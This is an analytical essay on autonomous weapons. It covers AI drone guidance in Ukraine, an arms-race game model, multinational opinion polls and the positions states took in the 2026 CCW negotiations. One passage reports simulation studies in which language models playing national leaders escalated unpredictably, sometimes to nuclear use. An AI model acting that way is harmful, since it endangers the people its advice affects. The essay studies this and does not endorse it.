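The account depends on Ukrainian officials and experts. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the published article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three victims. Even if every detail is right, a person chose to attack the petrol station, and the software chose only which part of it to hit. The victims might well have died even if the drone had worked perfectly, because an exploding propane tank is also dangerous to anyone nearby.

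Figures on accuracy are patchy. Breaking Defense reported in March 2025 that AI-guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit as remotely controlled ones. If half of an army's drones improved that much, it would score two to two and a half times as many hits overall. But a Ukrainian pilot quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms* called AI targeting "still raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly, and Newser reports that AI drones are often less precise than a skilled pilot. These claims are compatible, because AI guidance saves many attacks that jamming would have ruined, while a good pilot with a clear signal may still be more accurate.

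The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* gives a hit rate of 40 to 50 per cent for Russia's long-range Shahed drones on days when Russia launched 100 to 200 of them. In some very large or deep attacks, the rate fell to 5 per cent. This variation reflects Ukraine's air defences more than the drones' ability to choose targets. Rozouvan's source gave no hit rate for the Hornet.

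The documented military gain from delegation comes mainly from terminal guidance, which works after a person has selected the target. There is much less evidence that letting a drone select the target adds anything, except where no operator can reach the drone.

### What delegation can cost

Even a low error rate produces many errors when an army uses weapons in bulk. If it used 10,000 munitions in three months and one in a hundred attacked the wrong target, there would be 100 mistaken attacks. Some would hit the army's own side, as Patriot missiles did in Iraq.

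When both sides use automatic weapons, one side's errors can also compound the other's. Suppose rival navies with automatic defences patrol a disputed strait. A surveillance drone strays too close to a ship, and the ship's gun shoots it down. The other navy's software classifies the shot as the start of an attack and launches its own drones, and the first ship's systems respond to those. Each system has followed its rules, but no one on either side has decided to fight. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2018 report by Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, warns that such weapons are inherently unpredictable, particularly when several interact. Neither navy can test for this beforehand, because neither will share its software with the other.

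Using machines may sometimes calm a crisis. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Restraint would have been harder if a pilot had died. Losing machines is therefore less dangerous than letting them react to each other's attacks before a president can intervene.

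A related worry is that AI advising commanders could escalate a conflict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played the leaders of simulated nations and could negotiate trade deals, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five showed some escalation, which was occasionally sudden and hard to predict, and most chose violent or nuclear action in rare cases. Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025. The crises were invented and developers have since replaced most of these models, so the studies are a reason to test AI advisers carefully rather than evidence about weapons.

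Delegation may also make it easier for governments to start or continue wars, because fewer of their own soldiers die and voters seldom see the enemy's dead. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it could continue bombing Libya without Congress's approval, partly because American forces faced little danger. Those aircraft had pilots, so a state can escape the restraint of casualties without autonomous weapons. Casualties also do not restrain every government, as Russia has shown by fighting on for years despite enormous losses. The risk is greatest in democracies that fight far from home, where public reluctance to lose soldiers restrains leaders, and it hardly arises for a country under invasion.

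Armed groups could acquire the technology as well. The computer that apparently guided the Zaporizhzhia drone was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian module for robots that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia told The New York Times that it does not sell the module in Russia but cannot track every resale. According to The Insider, Ukrainian intelligence found another in a Russian cruise missile, manufactured after export restrictions had come into force. If sanctions cannot keep the part from Russia, they will probably not keep it from a well-funded militia. The militia would still need trained software, but it may be able to copy this from unexploded weapons, which any army that fires thousands of them will leave behind. Several of the Russian drones failed to explode, and Ukrainian experts could read their unencrypted code.

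The enemy can also study the software to fool it. A human pilot who sees a wooden tank may wonder why it has left no tracks in the mud, but a program responds to whatever its developers trained it to detect. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) discusses dummy targets with Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, a company that makes AI guidance for drones and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Dummies waste munitions, but disguised targets are a bigger problem. An army that expects drones to look for military trucks can move its supplies in ordinary vans, as Russia does. Axe's article shows a Hornet about to hit one. The attacker then has to give up those targets, have people choose them, or broaden the target profile to include vans, which civilians also drive.

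### How far the major militaries have gone

The United States has made the most public commitment to unmanned systems. In July 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put unmanned offensive and defensive systems under a single manager, as *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's drone programmes. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) adds that each armed service will set up its own component.

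The Autonomous Warfare Command has a short timetable. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, although according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if legislation did not pass. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up funds also depend on a bill that may not pass.

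The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. That could give American forces many more drones without leaving more decisions to any of them, so the command's name alone is poor evidence of how far the United States will delegate.

Ukraine has gone furthest in using AI guidance in combat. The New York Times' *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the country's defence ministry offered millions of drone videos to Ukrainian and allied companies for training AI, because Ukraine needed better targeting to compete with Russia. Russia introduced machine vision with its Lancet-3 munition in 2023. Ukraine says Russia has been testing fully autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026.

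Israel has had weapons that choose targets for decades, including the radar-hunting Harpy, which it sold to China in the 1990s. It has also relied heavily on targeting software in Gaza. China is the hardest to assess. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and at a parade in Beijing in September 2025 it displayed unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines. Displaying the machines does not show what commanders will let them do, so rivals have to guess, and cautious planners tend to assume the worst.

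### The race as a game between two states

Fujimoto and Benz recall the economist Thomas Schelling's point that arms control is possible because war is not a zero-sum game, so enemies can share an interest in avoiding certain outcomes. A simple model shows why those outcomes may still occur.

Two states, A and B, each decide whether to let weapons choose their own targets. A state that delegates alone gains a military advantage worth 5, and its rival loses 5. Every state that delegates also expects to lose 2 from accidents. If both delegate, the advantages cancel out and each loses another 1 because of the danger of escalation. The table lists A's payoff first. The numbers are invented, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters for the basic result.

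| | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **A delegates** | 3, −5 | −3, −3 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by delegating and 0 by holding back. If B delegates, A gets −3 by delegating and −5 by holding back. A therefore delegates whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both get −3, although both would get 0 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

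More generally, a state delegates in each case if:

rival holds back: gain from delegating alone > accident cost

rival delegates: loss from holding back alone > accident cost + escalation cost

Both conditions hold in the example, because 5 is more than 2 and more than 3. Changing the numbers changes the outcome.

| Situation | A delegates alone | A holds back alone | Both delegate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
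| Starting case | 3 | −5 | −3 | Both delegate |
| Advantage falls from 5 to 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −3 | Both hold back |
| Accident cost rises from 2 to 4.5 | 0.5 | −5 | −5.5 | One delegates and the other gives way |
| Accident cost rises to 6 | −1 | −5 | −7 | Both hold back |
| Delegating alone gains only 1, but holding back alone still loses 5 | −1 | −5 | −3 | Each does what it expects of the other |
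| B has a 75% chance of catching A, and vice versa | −1.5 | −3.5 | −3 | Each does what it expects of the other |

The last row assumes that the two states have agreed to hold back. If A cheats, B discovers it with probability *q* before A gains anything, and then delegates too. A can expect:

3 × (1 − *q*) + (−3) × *q* = 3 − 6*q*

A state gains from cheating only if the chance of discovery is below one half. Even a one-half chance of discovery may be difficult to achieve, because two drones can look identical and differ only in their software. Detection also doesn't remove the bad outcome, because A still does better by delegating if it is convinced that B will cheat.

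The military advantage of delegation shrinks when armies can get the same result another way. Fibre-optic cables make this possible at short range, and better air defences or convincing decoys would too. Larger losses from accidents discourage delegation only if the government that delegates bears them. A state that kills foreign civilians by mistake may lose almost nothing unless courts, allies or its own voters penalise it. A moderate rise in these losses could even be dangerous. If they rise to 4.5, each state wants to be the only one that delegates, so each has a reason to commit first and hope the other gives way.

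In the fifth case, neither state wants to exploit the other, but each fears being the only one to hold back. Fedorov said that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and that countries that have them will be protected. A leader who believes this will expect an enormous loss from holding back. But the comparison is doubtful, because nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that few states can build and nobody fires, whereas drones with cheap computers fly every day.

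The model leaves out several features of the real race. There are more than two players, including armed groups that would sign no agreement. States also choose repeatedly, which can help in peacetime because if A expects to deal with B for decades, the threat of future retaliation may be enough to deter it from cheating. But a country that may lose a war this year has little use for benefits that arrive in ten years. Governments also don't act as single decision-makers. Companies sell systems, brigades adapt them, and a unit under fire may switch on a function that its ministry has never approved. The model also treats delegation as all or nothing, though a state can let software finish attacks without letting it choose whom to attack. Finally, the table includes no payoff for civilians.

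McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will lead militaries to abandon human targeting completely. The fear is reasonable, but in the model that outcome isn't inevitable. It depends on weapons gaining an advantage from choosing their own targets, and nobody has yet measured that advantage.

### Delegating only in defence

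A state could let machines select targets on their own only when defending against missiles and drones, where the argument from speed is strongest and the targets carry no people. This would make crews and cities safer. If a person selected each target, the state could still use terminal guidance in its own attacks and keep most of the improvement that Ukraine has documented.

Better defences would also weaken a rival's reason to delegate. In the game, a defence that stopped 70 per cent of autonomous attacks would reduce the advantage from 5 to 1.5, the level at which both states hold back. If only one side has the defence, however, its government may be more willing to attack because it no longer fears retaliation.

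Amoroso and colleagues advised Germany to adopt a similar policy. German forces would keep automatic defences against military objects, under strict limits on their targets, design and use, but a person would have to approve every other target that software selected. Noel Sharkey co-wrote the report, so he could evidently accept a narrow exception, even though his own five levels would not let a ship's gun fire by itself.

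Limiting delegation to defence against drones is difficult. A system that shoots down drones may also shoot down aircraft with people on board, and it can protect an invading column as well as a hospital. The technology can also help in developing weapons against ground targets. Rozouvan notes that Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Hornet, also makes a system for intercepting drones. Software that can find and follow a small drone is a good starting point for software that follows a truck.

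Rules about hardware and place would help more than a promise to act defensively. A government could require that the weapon stay on a ship or at a fixed site, have a short range, and be physically unable to aim at the ground. Such limits are likely to last at sea, where navies have operated under them for decades. They will be much harder to maintain on a front line, where the surest way to stop a drone is often to kill its pilot before launch.

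## Finding out what the public will accept

A defence ministry that wants machines to guard its ships and cities needs voters to accept them. According to *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), public opinion can form a "permissive consensus" that lets leaders introduce military AI with little resistance, or campaigners can mobilise it against them. This consensus may not survive a bad accident, since most people have given these weapons very little thought.

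Public opinion may also have a place in the law of war, through the Martens Clause.

### The Martens Clause

The clause is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian diplomat at the 1899 Hague peace conference, and covers situations for which treaties have no specific rule. In the 1977 version, which Staiano quotes, civilians and combatants in such situations remain protected by principles derived from custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience". No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so campaigners rely heavily on the clause.

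Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons would violate both humanity and public conscience, so states must ban them. A statement published by the Arms Control Association also derives from the Martens Clause a more modest duty to consider the moral implications of any new weapon.

Other lawyers think the clause merely reminds states that customary law still binds them. When the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in the 1990s, Russia argued that the clause had become redundant, and Britain argued that it could not make a weapon illegal without a separate rule of customary law. On that view, even a unanimous opinion poll would not by itself make a weapon illegal. The court called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology" but gave little guidance on how to apply it.

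Even lawyers who give public conscience legal weight must decide how to identify it. A 2017 essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross distinguishes a sum of opinions from the conclusions people reach by deliberating. It gives expert opinion particular weight, but recommends testing it against the views of a broader public because vested interests can distort the debate. A quick online survey involves hardly any deliberation, so a government would be rash to rest a legal case on a percentage. The government could still use a survey to learn which weapons trouble people and why.

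### Six uses in nine countries

Between 28 January and 2 March 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adults online in each of nine countries for Jungherr and colleagues. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), so 4 is neutral. The first three uses in the table do not directly involve lethal force and the last three do. Within each group, the machine's share of the task increases from left to right.

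| Average rating | Analysing satellite images | Recommending evacuation routes | Jamming enemy signals with drones | Finding targets for air strikes | Suggesting attacks during combat | Destroying enemy units with no human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
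| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |

Respondents in every country rated the fully autonomous system lowest, but only the British rated it below neutral. It scored between 0.22 points (Taiwan) and 0.65 points (Germany) lower than a system that suggests attacks. Software that finds targets for air strikes, as Maven does, scored at least 4.67 in every country. But almost all the respondents answered before the strike on Minab, and their views may have changed since.

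The averages probably overstate support because they leave out people who gave no rating, and those who rated none of the six uses were more likely than others to reject lethal autonomy on principle. In France, 326 of the 1,000 respondents gave no rating for the autonomous system, compared with 97 in China. Jungherr and colleagues also advise caution in comparing countries, because people in different places may use the scale differently.

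### Who supports military AI

Jungherr and colleagues then examined which beliefs were associated with support for the six uses taken together. The figures below show how much higher or lower people rated military AI for each additional point on each belief's seven-point scale, with the other beliefs, age, gender and education held constant.

| Belief | Difference in support |
|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 |
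| Military force is sometimes necessary | +0.17 |
| AI poses serious risks to society | +0.10 |
| International rules and institutions work | +0.10 |
| Major powers behave responsibly | −0.02 |
| Machines must never make decisions about killing | −0.01 |

Moral opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no relationship with support across the six uses. When Jungherr and colleagues analysed the fully autonomous system separately, moral opposition did go with lower support, but belief in AI's benefits was about four times as strong a predictor. People in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain were more supportive if they distrusted Russia, and people in Britain and the United States were more supportive if they trusted the United States.

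If people judge military AI largely by what they think of AI in general, a backlash against chatbots or job losses could hurt a ministry's plans. This may already be a concern in the United States, where an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found widespread unease about AI. But the nine-country survey took place only once, so it cannot show that a change in people's opinion of AI in general would change their opinion of military AI.

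People who rated the risks of AI higher were slightly more supportive of its military use. The risks were unemployment, the manipulation of voters, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence. Before collecting any data, the researchers had predicted that people who worried about AI would be less willing to let armies use it.

One possible reason is that people who think AI is dangerous expect rivals to use it and conclude that their own country needs it too, like the states in the arms-race game that fear being the only one to hold back. Alternatively, people who think AI will transform society may expect it to do both great harm and great good. Another possibility is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which could also help explain why confidence in international rules was associated with support. The survey cannot distinguish between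 these explanations, so a government should not assume that frightening people about AI will win support for autonomous weapons.

### How wording changes the answer

Many respondents gave answers that are hard to reconcile. Germans agreed strongly (6.17 out of 7) that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, yet they rated the system that destroys enemy units by itself 4.15. In Taiwan the figures were 5.71 and 5.06. The wording probably explains much of the gap, because the second question describes a "defence system" that attacks "units" and doesn't mention deaths.

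Advocacy polls need the same scrutiny. *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco's statement on the annual US defence bill, cites a finding that 75 per cent of Americans want human judgment in decisions about lethal force. The figure comes from the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation commissioned in March, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its model. The 75 per cent agreed that such decisions should "involve meaningful human judgment" and not be left "entirely" to AI. Both Noel Sharkey and a general who thinks a commander's judgment at launch is enough could agree with that. Only 11 per cent of respondents disagreed, yet 29 per cent of all respondents said that AI weapons should sometimes be allowed to decide on their own to take a life.

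Other American polls vary even more. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) summarises a February survey for a technology think tank, and Fox News polled registered voters in March. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* lethal autonomous weapons reports a 2018 poll that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned.

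| Poll | What Americans answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Who should make the final decision on a strike that could kill people? | A human 93%, AI alone 7% |
| Morning Consult | Should a human always make the final decision before lethal force? | Yes 79% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Should an operator have to approve lethal force by an AI-powered system? | Support 73%, oppose 13% |
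| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Should AI weapons ever decide on their own to take a life? | No 57%, yes 29% |
| Ipsos | How do you feel about the use in war of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention? | Oppose 52%, support 24% |
| Gallup, via Axios | Should the United States develop AI-enabled weapons? | Oppose 48%, support 39% |
| Gallup, via Axios | And if another country is developing them? | Support 53% |

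These differences are too large to be sampling error. The polls span eight years, but changing opinion probably doesn't explain all the differences either, because several of the polls come from the same few weeks. The 93 per cent is so high partly because Fox News offered only one alternative, in which AI alone would have the final say. About four in ten voters in that poll were comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons, so at least three in ten must have held that view while also wanting a human to make the final decision. Some may have imagined weapons under human supervision, or had no clear idea of what "autonomous" meant.

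The Gallup questions cover a broader class of weapons and concern their development rather than their use, a distinction the public also makes. In the Morning Consult survey, only 21 per cent wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, but 71 per cent agreed that it should research and develop them to defend against enemies, even if it chose not to deploy them.

Opinion in the Ipsos poll also differed widely between countries. Across all 26, 61 per cent opposed the weapons and 22 per cent supported them, but in India 50 per cent supported them and 37 per cent opposed them, while Israelis split evenly at 41 per cent each. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a later YouGov poll, commissioned by the campaign, in which 73 per cent of respondents in ten EU countries wanted their government to work towards an international ban.

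### Giving people a reason to say yes

The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that a majority opposed autonomous weapons. She used "killer robots" for some respondents and "fully autonomous weapons" for others, because critics had accused campaigners of using the first term to scare people. Carpenter (2013) reported in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* that opposition was highest among serving troops, at 73 per cent, compared with 63 per cent among veterans. By contrast, the Fox News poll found that 54 per cent of voters who had served were uncomfortable with autonomous weapons, compared with nearly two-thirds of all voters. The two surveys asked different questions, so the results only hint that military opinion has softened.

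Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, objected that earlier surveys had asked about autonomous weapons without context. In his experiments, Americans were more willing to develop them when other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. He concluded that opposition was "contextual, as with nuclear weapons". Carpenter replied in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that Horowitz had primed people by telling them to assume the weapons would protect troops and work better than the alternatives.

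Both have a point. A government will rarely face the choice in the abstract, so it is useful to know that people care about soldiers' lives. But the experiment took for granted the claim that most needs evidence. If respondents had been asked to assume that the weapons would shoot surrendering soldiers, many more would probably have opposed them, and that wouldn't have measured the public's conscience either.

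Later studies examined why people object. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) classifies attitudes by whether they are moral convictions and whether they concern the weapon itself or its results. One person may be morally certain that no machine should ever kill, while another is equally certain that armies must use whatever spares civilians. Better accuracy could change the second person's view of autonomous weapons but not the first's. Using two surveys of Americans, Horowitz and Maxey find that moral conviction is common, that opponents have varied reasons and that some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

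Concern about errors seems to matter more than dignity. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, another experiment on Americans, found that attitudes depended significantly on whether people thought autonomous weapons more prone to error than human-operated ones. It found limited evidence of concern about undignified killing. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were the most supportive, and they were nearly the most supportive in the nine-country survey, but people in China may hesitate to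 criticise their armed forces in any poll.

### What a government can infer

A government can be fairly confident that its public objects most to machines that kill with no human involvement. It cannot infer that people object to military AI in general, or that they want any particular form of control. A rule requiring human approval would be popular in the United States, but few voters are likely to ask how long the person approving has to decide. Officials who want that person to have enough time will have to insist on it without much public pressure.

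Americans may also want restraint to be mutual. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that majorities in both parties favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. That is consistent with Gallup's finding that support for building AI weapons rises when another country builds them. A government with public support for a treaty could therefore lose that support if it gave up the weapons while rivals kept theirs.

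The nine-country survey did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, and it is hard to guess how people at war would answer. Ukrainians might welcome weapons that keep their soldiers out of the kill zone, but living under Russian drones might also turn them against such weapons. Feeling threatened does not have a simple effect on opinion. Taiwan and Finland both fear a powerful neighbour, yet Taiwan gave the autonomous system its highest rating and Finland gave it one of its lowest. A peacetime survey may therefore be a poor guide to what the same public would accept after an invasion.

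Before relying on public support, a ministry should ask the public about the weapon it intends to buy. Jungherr and colleagues did not ask about guns that shoot only at missiles, for example, which might face much less opposition than a system that destroys "enemy units". The ministry's questions should specify what the weapon may attack, where it will operate and who can stop it. One group of respondents should hear the best estimate of the weapon's error rate, another the case for the weapon, another the case against it, and another no argument. If support depends on an optimistic error rate, the ministry should expect to lose that support when the weapon performs worse.

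## Choosing where to draw the line

A government that knows what its public will accept still has to specify which weapons it would forbid. The strictest position requires a person to approve every attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban autonomous weapons that attack people or behave unpredictably, and restrict the rest. Several European governments would ban only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The United States prefers a flexible standard of human judgment, and Russia wants no new limits.

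In September 2026, after three years of work, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) agreed on elements for a possible set of international rules. The group works by consensus, so the changes each government fought for reveal more about what it wants than the agreed text does.

### Human approval of every attack

Under this rule, no weapon may strike until a person has approved that particular target. The rule is simple to state and fairly simple to check, because every strike should have a recorded decision by a named person. Nobody has to work out how large a search area is acceptable or whether a lorry full of soldiers counts as a vehicle or as people.

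Support for the rule comes mostly from academics and campaigners. They include Noel Sharkey, whose standard is stricter, and Amoroso and colleagues, who would exempt automatic defences against military objects. No major military power accepts the rule in its pure form.

The main difficulty is again that the rule would forbid the automatic mode of ship defence guns. Türkiye objects more broadly. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegation said in September that references to control should not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

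An exception for incoming missiles would resolve the objection about ship guns with little risk to civilians. A government that chose this position would also need standards for the approval to keep it from becoming a formality.

### A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for a narrower ban. States could not develop or use autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or that have a target profile representing people. The ICRC also wants to prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit.

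All other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The law of war lets armies attack some civilian objects if the enemy is using them for military purposes. A bus carrying soldiers to the front is a lawful target, but it may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time a weapon finds it. A tank does not change function in this way, so the risk of a mistake is lower.

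The ICRC's main reason for protecting people, including enemy soldiers, from autonomous weapons is that the law forbids attacks on fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. A weapon would have to recognise all of them, and the ICRC struggles to imagine a realistic battle without a significant risk of violations. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, which may use force only when absolutely necessary, and to armed groups and criminals.

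Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for the same ban on anti-personnel weapons and for rules that secure meaningful human control. Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "by design or in practice". The September text does not include such a ban. On 3 December, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, called on states to reconsider one.

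The hardest case for the ICRC is an autonomous gun that guards a fenced and mined strip of border where no civilian goes. If the gun makes no more mistakes than a sentry would, the ban saves no civilians, and the state must put a soldier in danger to do the same job. The ICRC can reply that an enemy soldier may still try to surrender there, and that somebody may later move the gun to a prison or a demonstration. This is a good reply as long as machines cannot reliably recognise surrender. If they could, most of the remaining case for the ban would rest on dignity and the danger of misuse.

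The ban also depends on what triggers the weapon. A weapon that recognises tanks would be legal even though it kills their crews. Anyone who believes that no machine should ever select a human being for death will find this inconsistent. The rule makes more sense as protection for people who give up, because a crew can leave its tank, but a weapon that recognises people could still attack a surrendering infantryman.

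### A ban on weapons that nobody could use lawfully

A two-tier approach prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. The ICRC proposes this approach, but France, Germany and several other European states would accept a much smaller category of prohibited weapons.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, shows how this could work. It prohibits weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law. For all other autonomous weapons, it lists restrictions:

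- The user should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning during use.
- People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should be able to disable or destroy itself.
- The weapon should stay within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

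A small first tier is attractive because armed forces that already use autonomous weapons might accept it. At a preparatory meeting in September, Singapore's delegate said that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and operating these weapons stayed outside it. The remark comes from an automatic, unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

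Critics point out that weapons nobody can use lawfully are already illegal, and the ICRC warns against a text that would "merely restate" humanitarian law. A ban on only those weapons would also miss most of the dangerous ones, because almost any weapon can be used lawfully somewhere. For example, a drone that cannot tell a tank from a tractor would be unlawful to use over farmland, but a commander could lawfully use it in a stretch of desert that contained only a column of tanks. Because the drone has a lawful use, the ban would not cover it.

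The December draft addressed this in a separate provision, which prohibited any use of a weapon whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit "in the circumstances of their use". It would have prohibited using the drone over farmland but allowed it in the desert. Brazil and the ICRC complained at the September meeting that the final text had left this prohibition out.

Governments removed much else in the last week. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the deletions, and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Because the first tier is small, almost all the protection must come from the restrictions, so losing them matters more than it would under the ICRC's proposal.

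### A flexible standard of human judgment

The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and Amoroso and Tamburrini's conditional rules both rest on the sound observation that the right amount of control depends on the weapon and where it is used. Israel has long spoken of human judgment in terms similar to the American standard. A fixed rule written for today's software may also prevent armies from adopting safer systems.

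At the September meeting, the American delegation asked for more time to clarify how existing law applies to these weapons. It also proposed that states voluntarily share how they carry out their legal duties. It did not name any weapon it would prohibit.

Outsiders can rarely show that a state has broken a standard this flexible, because the state decides both what the standard means and whether it has complied. If a defence ministry decided that releasing a weapon over a city for a whole day involved an appropriate level of judgment, an ally who disagreed could not point to a limit that the ministry had exceeded.

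A government could fix some of this by publishing examples of the control it requires for particular weapons. Legislators can also ask a minister to name a weapon that engineers could build today but the standard would prohibit. If the minister cannot name one, the standard is a procedure for approving weapons rather than a limit on them.

### Existing law as sufficient

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm in war, that human control was important, and that each state should choose the form of that control. Türkiye also opposes a binding treaty and insists that the words "control" and "human judgment" in the agreed text create no new legal standard.

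The case for this position is stronger than its supporters' motives might suggest. Humanitarian law covers every attack with every weapon. That includes attacks on targets recommended by software, which most proposals for new rules leave out. A treaty on one technology can become outdated, and it may also encourage armies to assume that anything it does not forbid is acceptable.

However, existing duties do not specify how much a commander must know when a weapon will choose the target later. One officer may take "feasible precautions" to mean releasing a weapon for ten minutes over an area that a scout has just checked. Another may release the same weapon for a day and claim to have followed the same rule. Existing law also leaves enemy soldiers open to attack by machines at any time unless they are wounded or surrendering.

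Letting each state choose its own form of control makes this worse. Russia, for example, would decide for itself whether it had enough control over the Molniya drone that reportedly killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

### What governments and campaigners would prohibit

Most governments say more about procedure than about weapons. At the September meeting, the eight governments in the table below mainly welcomed the agreed text and discussed what should happen next. Some of their older proposals are more specific. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European states proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. In 2023 Britain, the United States and several allies proposed draft articles that would prohibit, among other weapons, autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians.

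| State or group | Position in August or September 2026 | What it would prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots | States must go further than the agreed elements | Weapons that target people, and use without meaningful human control |
| Austria | People must always stay in control, and a protocol should separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones | Not specified in September, but it regretted the late deletions |
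| France | Prohibitions on some weapons and regulation of others | Weapons completely outside human control and a chain of command (2022) |
| Germany | Would have liked more in the text, but calls it an excellent result | The same as France (2022) |
| United Kingdom | Further work should rest on humanitarian law | Weapons that are unlawful by design (2023) |
| India | The text is a strong foundation, but rules must not stigmatise technology or impede legitimate research | Nothing specific in September |
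| Israel | The text does not settle what form any rules should take | Nothing specific in September |
| China | Supports the continuous development of rules | Weapons that have five features together (2022) |
| Russia | No convincing case for new limits | Nothing beyond existing law |

The ban that France and Germany proposed in 2022 is narrow, like China's, although the two countries sound much closer to Austria. It would cover weapons that operate completely outside a chain of command, which armies rarely use because somebody has to order the launch. The proposal would therefore restrain armies mainly through its rules for the weapons that remain legal, and France said in September that several of those rules still needed work.

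### How China can support a ban that covers little

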